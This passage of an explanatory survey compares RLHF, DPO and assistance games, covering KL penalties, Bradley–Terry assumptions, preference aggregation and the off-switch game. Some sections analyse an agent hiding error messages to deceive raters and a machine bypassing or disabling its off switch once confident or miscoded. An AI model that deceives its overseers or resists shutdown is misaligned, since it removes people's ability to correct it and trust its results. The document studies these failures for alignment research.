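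The teacher experiment supports part of the theory. The imitator left enough probability on a simple, unhelpful pattern, and the trained policy adopted it. The experiment did not test whether highly rewarded behavior tends to be simple, or measure the policy's divergence from real conversations. Cohen and colleagues instead argue that fewer than one in 22,000 (e^10) recorded conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering with silence, which is a plausible guess. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

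The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the person that are still plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. If one plausible hypothesis gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. As long as the set contains the true description of the person, which the method can ensure with high probability, a policy within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the person. However, the system sometimes has to wait for help, and no one yet has a practical way to compute the imitator for a large model.

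### Faster learning when the errors can shrink

The KL penalty has a clearer benefit when the errors come only from a shortage of data. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove that, for small enough ε, coming within ε of the best possible value of the KL-penalized objective under the true reward takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(βε). Earlier analyses gave a number proportional to 1/ε². With the new result, halving ε takes twice as much data instead of four times as much.

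The improvement comes from the shape of the objective. Near the optimum, a small error in the reward changes the policy slightly, and a slight change of policy costs very little. The proof makes this precise:

shortfall ≤ (1/β) × average squared error of the reward,

where the average is over responses from the optimal policy for some mixture of the true and the learned reward. Suppose that two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference, and that β = 1. If the reward model puts one of them 0.2 points ahead, the shortfall is 0.0050. If it puts that response 0.1 points ahead, the shortfall is 0.0012, a quarter as much. Squared error typically falls in proportion to 1/n with n comparisons, and the shortfall falls with it.

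Zhao and colleagues collect data in two stages to control the reward model's error on the responses the trained policy will produce. They first gather comparisons of the reference policy's responses, fit a reward model and compute its optimal policy. They then gather comparisons of that policy's responses and refit the reward model on the data from both stages. Poor coverage by the reference policy adds to the number of comparisons needed in the first stage but doesn't multiply the number needed in the second.

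They also prove that, in the hardest cases, every method needs at least a constant times the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² samples, again ignoring the size of the reward class. The two rates are equal when ε = β, so the faster rate appears only once the shortfall ε is below roughly β. Some reasoning recipes use β = 0.001, which would require a shortfall below roughly 0.001, a very demanding level of accuracy.

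The guarantee needs much the same conditions as the equivalence of DPO and RLHF: Bradley–Terry choices, a realizable reward, good coverage and exact optimization. The reward must also be bounded, and the number of comparisons needed grows with e^B, where B is the highest possible reward.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the fast rates to f-divergence penalties, a family that includes forward and reverse KL. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) under the reference policy. One of the paper's two algorithms adds a bonus for uncertain responses, and its total shortfall over T rounds grows as log T. The other samples more often where a small error in the reward would change the policy most, and its shortfall after T rounds is proportional to 1/T.

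These proofs assume a finite reward class that contains the true reward, and a function f whose derivative is invertible and undefined at zero. The condition on f excludes total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence, but allows the sum of KL and chi-squared that chi-squared preference optimization uses. The bound has a smaller constant for this mixed penalty than for KL alone. In simulations with ten actions and a linear reward, the mixed penalty also left a smaller shortfall than KL. Sampling from the current policy did nearly as well as the new algorithms, because a regularized policy already explores at random.

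These results differ from the failures above because they assume that the reward class contains the true reward, so enough of the right comparisons will remove every error. The inequality between shortfall and squared error holds without that assumption, so it still applies to a reward model that stays wrong. But it then averages the squared error over responses that training has already shifted toward the reward model's mistakes.

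## What do both methods assume about the people who give feedback?

More comparisons can correct a reward model only if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, with the log odds of preferring one response to another equal to the difference in their scores. For this to hold, everyone who gives feedback must assign the same value, or utility, to a given response and see everything that affects that value. Their random errors must also follow a logistic curve. DPO maximizes the same likelihood, so it needs the same assumptions.

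### Noise

The usual derivation, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out, starts with a person who has a utility u(y) for each response. In every comparison, the person adds a random error to both utilities and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale s, the difference between two errors is logistic, and

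P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( (u(y₁) − u(y₂)) / s ).

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that other error distributions lead to other losses. The choice of distribution also affects the learned reward. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and C to D 99% of the time. The utility gap between C and D is then 2.1 times the gap between A and B with logistic noise, but 1.8 times with normal noise.

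Only the ratio u/s appears in the formula, so a reward model fitted to unlimited data learns r = u/s. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective is then proportional to

π_ref(y) exp( u(y) / (sβ) ).

Doubling the noise s therefore has the same effect as doubling β, which is to keep the policy closer to the reference. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling s reduces how often raters label a pair correctly from 90% to 75%. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference and β = 1, the optimal policy's probability for the better one also falls from 90% to 75%.

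The two quantities still differ in kind, because s is a property of the raters and β is the developer's choice. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that a developer who wants a KL coefficient of λ, measured in units of real utility, should set DPO's β to λ/s. Standard DPO assumes that s is 1. Developers can't infer s from comparisons alone, but if it were the same on every topic, they could offset it by lowering β. However, raters may well be noisier about tax law than about jokes. A single β would then keep the policy closer to the reference on tax questions, even if good answers matter just as much there.

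In DPO training, β also scales the gradient, so a very small β can keep the policy near the reference by slowing training. When Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model by plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the divergence from the reference was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but it stayed near zero at β = 0.0005. Adaptive optimizers, which most developers use, partly offset this effect.

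### Which rewards can comparisons tell apart?

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the data is unlimited, comparisons of single responses leave only the harmless constant for each prompt undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains unknown when an agent acts over many steps. Comparisons of complete episodes can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping that shifts every episode's total by the same amount. They also provide no information about steps that the agent could never reach. Neither gap matters while the environment stays the same. If the agent moves to an environment where it can reach new states, the learned reward for those states could be anything.

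These results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. A rater who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the responses, so they would give the same answers for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 as for 0, 1 and 100. In the earlier three-response example at β = 1, the optimal policy produces the best response 53% of the time with the first set of rewards and practically always with the second. Noisy comparisons contain more information than noiseless ones because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the rewards of two responses are. Skalse and colleagues caution that real people are unlikely to fit the assumed model exactly.

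### When people want different things

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between labelers as noise, whether it comes from mistakes or from different values. The 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers could arise if they all had the same values and each made a random mistake in 16% of comparisons, or if they made no mistakes and 16% of them held the opposite view.

The difference matters when some people care more than others. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B by 3 units, the other 40% prefer B by 10 units, and s = 1. The first group chooses A 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 57% of comparisons:

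0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.57.

A reward model fitted to this data gives A a reward 0.29 higher than B, but average utility favors B by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 units. If both responses are equally likely under the reference and β = 0.1, exact RLHF and DPO produce A 95% of the time, while the optimal policy for average utility would almost never produce A. The logistic curve is nearly flat for large gaps, so the strength of the second group's preference has little effect on how often A wins. If that group preferred B by 3 units instead of 10, A would win 59% of comparisons instead of 57%.

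Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe what happens in general. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context", and the rater's identity is one example. When labelers compare every pair equally often and the reward can be any function, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a response's average chance of winning against the others, and it takes its name from a voting rule. Without regularization, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each response a,

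Σ σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ P(a preferred to b),

where both sums run over the other responses b. The left side rises with r(a), so the response that wins most often gets the highest reward.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two of them prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 of the 15 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward even though three of the five people prefer blue to both alternatives. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, although only 40% do. If nobody had been asked about green, blue would have got the highest reward.

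Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three people who prefer blue claimed to like green more than red, red's wins would drop from 7 to 4, and blue would have the highest reward.

DPO has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with unlimited data, DPO's ratios π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts. IPO's reward is itself a Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the exact result requires unrestricted reward functions, so it doesn't carry over to every reward model.

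Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward can rank responses correctly by average utility even when people disagree. Under mild conditions, it does so if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. But they also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that identifying the types of rater in a population requires rankings of at least three responses, so anonymous comparisons of two responses are not enough.

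### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and the same noise. (Their β is 1/s here, not the KL coefficient.) If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

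D = (1/2s) · (1 + e^(−1/s)) / (1 − e^(−1/s))

when there are many possible responses. Without a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF is at most D².

| Noise scale s | Better response chosen when utilities are 1 and 0 | D | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bound gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel. For example, suppose that s = 0.1 and that 4.8% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the rest give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. Every comparison is then 50–50, so the data don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though its average utility is five times that of any other.

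With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in 1/s. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, people mostly compare A and B with a popular response C, which the reference policy almost never gives. Suppose s is 0.1 and nearly everyone assigns utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1 to A, B and C, but one person in 5,000 cares only about B. Both A and B almost always lose to C, but because of that minority, B wins slightly more often against C than A does. If labelers almost never compare A with B directly, B gets the higher reward. The KL constraint rules out C, so the policy moves to B, whose average utility is 1/500 of A's.

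In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF. The construction is extreme and requires comparison data very different from the reference policy's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can be when the two match, as they do in the basic form of DPO. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, focuses on this mismatch and analyzes RLHF with clipped rewards. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and it shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier paper.

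### When raters can't see everything

Even a single rater with stable values can mislead training if they can't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) assumes that a rater sees only some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares episodes by their expected value under that belief. With unlimited data and deterministic observations, RLHF then learns how good an episode looks to the rater instead of how good it is.

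One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 1, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −1, because the user finds out too late. A rater who sees a log without errors thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked and a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, so the rater gives the log a score of 0.8.

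| What happened | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, error visible | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, error hidden | −1 | 0.8 |
| Success, short log | 1 | 0.8 |
| Success, long log that proves it | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as making raters overestimate the result more, as when the agent hides an error. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of hiding an error rather than showing it by e^8, or about 3,000. Overjustification means accepting a worse result so that raters underestimate it less, as with the long log, which takes 0.1 units' worth of the user's time to read. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to the rater isn't truly optimal, it must show at least one of these failures.

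Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because it only measures the rater's impression more accurately. The bias would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. If the developers instead knew what raters believe after each observation, they could sometimes infer the true values from the feedback. In other cases, the feedback would still be consistent with very different values, and a policy trained on the wrong ones could perform arbitrarily badly.

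Another remedy is to collect feedback after the consequences of a response are known. *RLHS* (2025) simulates these consequences before asking for feedback, and reports better alignment with users' actual utility than with feedback given in advance. Its comparisons used AI feedback in place of human feedback, and the method can only reveal consequences that the simulation includes.

### Replacing the single reward

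Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation d for each response, and the probability that people prefer a to b is

Φ( (m_a − m_b) / √(d_a² + d_b²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution is a sign that raters judged a response by different standards. Unlike a posterior over rewards, it doesn't become narrow as data accumulates.

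They tested the idea on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. The reward models then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get a chatbot to do something harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. A distributional model that ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their score distributions did so in 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from using the bottom of the distribution, since the same model scored the harmful response higher in 32% of pairs without it. The team tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

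Game-theoretic methods drop the score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that models like Bradley–Terry force preferences to be transitive, meaning that people who prefer A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Groups of people can easily break this rule. If three equally large groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. AI judges can be inconsistent too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of a stronger form of transitivity in every combination of model and dataset it tested.

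*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the three-group cycle, it gives each option a third of the time. With a KL penalty, the solution is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp( P(y preferred to π*) / β ).

This is still a tilted distribution, but the reward of a response is now its chance of beating the policy's own responses, so π* appears on both sides of the equation.

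Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, D, even with a KL constraint and regardless of which pairs people compare. Its policy wins at least half the time against every policy within the constraint, including the one with the highest average utility, which limits how far its own average utility can fall below the highest. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning picks blue in the five-person example. It still picks A when 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, because it too uses only which option wins each comparison.

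A system that knows something about its users can give different users different policies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that developers define in advance and that may overlap. Its method uses one comparison per person to learn a policy whose distortion approaches at most D for every group at once. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. However, when group membership is unrelated to what people prefer, no method of this kind can guarantee a distortion below D.

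## How do assistance games model the same problem, and what do they guarantee?

Nash learning and its variants change what developers do with people's comparisons, but people still only judge the model's output. In an assistance game, the person and the machine are both players. They act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward is, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does.

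### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by these parts:

- states s of the world, which both players see
- one set of actions for the human and another for the machine
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; w) that both players receive, where a_H and a_R are the human's and the machine's actions and only the human knows the parameter w
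- a prior over the starting state and w, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The best pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. The machine's objective is the person's reward, whatever it learns about w. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should help that person get coffee, not start to want coffee for itself.

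After each human action, the machine updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

P(w | s, a_H) ∝ P(w) · π_H(a_H | s, w).

The likelihood here is the human's policy, π_H, which gives the probability of each action for a person who wants w. It plays the same role as the Bradley–Terry model in RLHF, but inference produces a posterior over reward functions instead of a single estimate.

Finding the best pair of policies for two agents with different information is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in an assistance game, this problem reduces to a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that can't see the whole state. The reduction uses a coordinator who doesn't know w. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the machine and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible w. The human follows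 the rule, and the coordinator learns something about w from the resulting action. The POMDP's state is just the pair (s, w), because w is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. So some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the machine's belief about w.

The reduced problem is still hard to solve. With three human actions and ten possible values of w, the coordinator has 3^10, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that exact algorithms take time exponential in the number of rules, and that the reduction gives the best policy only if the human always picks the optimal action.

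### Why the best human behavior may be to teach

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person it observes acts as if alone. An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why someone who wants to be understood should act differently. A person values each paperclip at w and each staple at 1 − w, and the machine starts with a uniform prior over w between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

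Suppose w = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a person acting alone would make two staples. A machine that expects this behavior infers that w is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. The total is 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine infers that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each. The total is then 51, about 4 higher, even though the person's first move was worth 0.02 less.

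In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever w lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The lower limit is where the value of 92 staples, 92(1 − w), equals 51. Only 11% of possible values of w fall in this range, so teaching raises the average total from 69 to 69.27.

Teaching made a larger difference in a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. A demonstrator that acts as if alone goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the machine learns little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator that teaches also visits the second-best area, and machines that learned from these demonstrations chose better routes. An algorithm produced the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't measure how well real people teach.

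### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a machine that a person can switch off. The machine has a plan whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. It can bypass the switch and carry out the plan at once, turn itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 or −8 with equal probability, so acting at once is worth 1 on average. A person who knows the true value will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so deferring to them is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. In general, if the plan is worth U, deferring to a perfectly informed and rational person is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the average of U, which is the value of acting at once, or 0, which is the value of doing nothing. Deferring is strictly better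 than both if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

The result depends on the link between the person's choice and U. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the machine would do better to act.

People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

½ × 10(1 − e) − ½ × 8e = 5 − 9e,

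which beats acting only while e is below 4/9. A more realistic assumption is that people err less often when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logistic function for this, so the choice at the switch follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the plan compared to an option worth 0. With a noise scale of 5, the person wrongly stops the good plan 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 17% of the time. Deferring is then worth 3.73.

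As the machine becomes more certain, it has less reason to defer. Let p be its probability that the plan is worth +10.

| p | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 8.2% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | none |

In the last row, the machine is indifferent if the person never errs, and it bypasses the switch if the person might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the person first communicates a preference, proving that with an imperfectly rational person, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

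The incentive to defer can shrink much faster than the uncertainty. If U has a normal distribution with a mean of 1, halving its standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the gain from deferring to a perfect human from 0.083 to 0.004, a factor of about 20.

Always deferring would also be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

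### Asking, waiting and keeping options open

The off-switch game has a single decision. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) studies longer games and compares assistance with reward learning, which first estimates a reward from feedback and then acts on the estimate. A machine in an assistance game can choose when to learn, because learning and acting are part of the same plan. The paper illustrates three kinds of behavior in small simulated environments, such as a kitchen where a robot bakes pies.

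The machine asks a question only if the answer could change what it does. In the paperclip game, a machine that knows w is between 0.6 and 0.9 will make 90 paperclips whatever the exact value is, so asking for it would waste the person's time. A method that asks about whatever is most uncertain might ask anyway.

The machine also waits for information if the information is worth the delay. Suppose the person in the off-switch example is away, and each step of waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 10%. If deferring to the person would be worth 5 without the delay and acting now is worth 1, the machine should wait up to 15 steps.

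Meanwhile, it can do work that will be useful whatever the answer is. The kitchen robot makes the dough first, since every pie needs it, and waits to choose the filling until the person can say which one they want. These behaviors follow from maximizing an uncertain reward while accounting for what the machine may learn about it later, so nobody programs them separately.

### When the machine's model is wrong

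All these results assume that the machine's beliefs are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. In its example, a safe option is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52w, where w is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error and computes 2 + 52w instead.

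The faulty machine's expected value for the risky option is either 2 or 54. Both are higher than the value of the safe option or of shutting down, so no instruction can change its decision, even though it is uncertain about w and updates correctly. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever they do.

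Carey compares this with a machine that has to obey a shutdown command because of a separate piece of code. The person can then order the safe option and shut the machine down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. However, if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route where the command doesn't work, it takes that route and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because then even a machine without the error shuts down and does nothing useful.

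A wrong prior has the same effect as the sign error. If the machine gives zero probability to the plan being worth −8, as in the last row of the table above, it can only interpret pressing the switch as a mistake. The theorems also need the players to agree on the prior. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by having nature draw U from a distribution that both players know, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* acknowledges that this shared knowledge is unlikely in practice.

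Carey argues for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system is wrong. He thinks it is quite feasible to still describe a system with this module as an assistance game. The module seems the right response to the sign error, since more uncertainty about w would not have helped.

The machine's model of the person can also be wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot who build a shape from four blocks, with two already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if building the shape alone. Someone who wants the tall shape could start with either block, so seeing a side block raises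 the robot's probability that the person wants the wide shape only from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, the probability rises to one third, and the robot puts the last block on top. The person therefore cannot get the wide shape, however rational the robot assumes they are.

A pragmatic robot expects the person to teach it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put a block on top, because this leaves no doubt, so the robot concludes that a block on the side means the wide shape. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot's prior.

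But suppose the person isn't teaching and places the first block at random when both placements suit the tall shape. If 80% of people want the tall shape, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong one 40% of the time, while the literal robot does so 20% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this worry, but reply that the pragmatic robot still responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the outcome. That is a good argument for experienced users, who can learn how the robot interprets their actions, but a weaker one for other users.

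### What happens when there is nothing left to learn?

Another objection, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference, is that deference is temporary. Once the machine has learned everything it can from people, it no longer has a reason to let them correct it. This can happen quickly in the off-switch example. Suppose the person errs 20% of the time and the machine considers the same plan twice. If the person allows it the first time, p rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Acting is then worth 6.4 and deferring 6.08, so the machine acts without asking the second time.

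If the machine's beliefs are right, this is what the person should want, because the plan does better on average without the person's mistakes. The objection is strongest when combined with Carey's. A machine that considers only wrong reward functions will settle on one of them as evidence accumulates, and will then stop deferring as confidently as a machine that has found the right one. A model in which w can change over time keeps some uncertainty, but only about the changes the model allows.

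Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a related limit, which is that the person in their game is the only source of information about U. If the machine could find out for itself whether the plan is worth +10 or −8, it could disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. That would be worth 5, compared with 5 − 9e for deferring, so the machine would do better to bypass the person if there were any chance of human error.

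### AssistanceZero

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac report that later work reduced the cost of solving assistance games exponentially, but that exact planning is still too slow to use while a machine is acting. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, looked for good approximate solutions instead. In their game, a person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten types of block. The parameter w is the finished house, which only the person can see. There are about 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the grid closer to the goal and costs 1 point if it does the opposite. (The printed formula has the sign the wrong way round, though the text is clear.)

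Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and trained an assistant to respond to it, which turns the game into a single-agent POMDP. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, did badly. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to place almost none. It built 0% of the house with basic PPO and 7% with two changes to training. One change rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which they warn could be dangerous because an assistant might then stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

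AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible moves. A network takes the history of the game as input and outputs a policy, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action. A tree search uses these outputs to simulate what would happen after each move. Working with the same simulated human as the PPO assistant, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

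An assistant trained with an unrealistic human model might fail with real people, so the team compared eight human models, using recordings of five people over 18 games. Models trained only to maximize reward finished nearly the whole house in five minutes, while people finished 42% of the house in that time. Models trained only to imitate people made small errors that accumulated and built too slowly. The team chose piKL, which uses search to improve on imitation. It finished 75% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people.

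They then compared three ways to train an assistant. The first trains a model to predict what the human would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The second starts from that model and trains it to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning. The table gives results with the simulated human on houses not used in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
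|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The experiment supports assistance games over imitation but doesn't test them against RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF would require people to compare single moves, which is hard because more than half of an assistant's moves are just steps in some direction. The imitation baseline also had little data, since it learned from the expert's half of those 18 games.

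Human players built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone and with each of three assistants in random order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Players were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The study did not include an off switch, so it did not test whether assistance games make machines easier to stop.

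### Proofs for simpler games

AssistanceZero has no proof that its policy is close to optimal. Two papers from July 2026 have such proofs, but for simpler games. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games, like the block-building example, in which every goal has its own signaling action and signaling doesn't reduce the reward. In these games, one round of reasoning about what a teacher would do gives an optimal pair of policies. Their algorithm first checks whether a game has this property, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The paperclip game doesn't have it, because teaching slightly reduces the reward.

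*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a game that repeats for T rounds with a new w each time. What the machine learns about w in one round need not hold in the next, so the players are learning how to communicate. The number of possible policy pairs grows exponentially. With ten values of w and five actions for each player, there are already about 30 billion.

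Polynomial-time algorithms for both players are guaranteed to earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore halves when the game lasts about 16 times as long. If the players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to machine policies, the shortfall grows only as √T, and the average halves when the game lasts four times as long. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

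The machine in this game also observes the reward after each round, which makes learning easier than it would be from human actions alone. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm too, one that rarely changes strategy, so that the machine has time to adapt.

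## What do RLHF and DPO lack that an assistance game has, and can it be added?

RLHF is an assistance game with restrictions on what each player can do and when. Rohin Shah and colleagues worked out this relationship in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*.

### RLHF as a restricted assistance game

Let w stand for the whole reward function, so that w(x,y) is the value of response y to prompt x. The restricted game has two phases:

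1. The human sees a prompt and two responses, and can only choose the first response or the second. Nobody earns any reward yet.
2. The machine receives prompts and writes one response to each. Both players earn w(x,y), minus the KL penalty, and the human can't do anything.

A script picks the comparisons in the first phase, and the human chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The best machine for this game would keep a posterior over w and write responses that do well on average under that posterior. RLHF and DPO simplify further by using one best-fitting reward instead of the posterior.

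Under these restrictions, the machine learns nothing after deployment because the human can't act in the second phase. It also has no reason to wait for permission, since the value of deferring in the off-switch game comes entirely from what the person does next. The machine can't ask the questions that would help it most because a script picks the comparisons. The human can't teach because they have only two actions and a fixed way of choosing between them. A user who rewords a question or stops a long reply also reveals something about w, but the restricted game can't use that evidence.

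The people also change between the phases. Labelers make the comparisons and users write the prompts, so the learned reward describes the labelers' preferences. In an assistance game, the assistant maximizes the reward of the person who acts, and w can differ between users.

Real systems break some of these restrictions. Developers can return to the first phase with new comparisons, and a prompt can contain the earlier messages of a conversation. The table compares the basic forms.

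| | RLHF | DPO | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Nothing, once the reward model is fitted | Nothing, once the policy is fitted | The reward parameter w |
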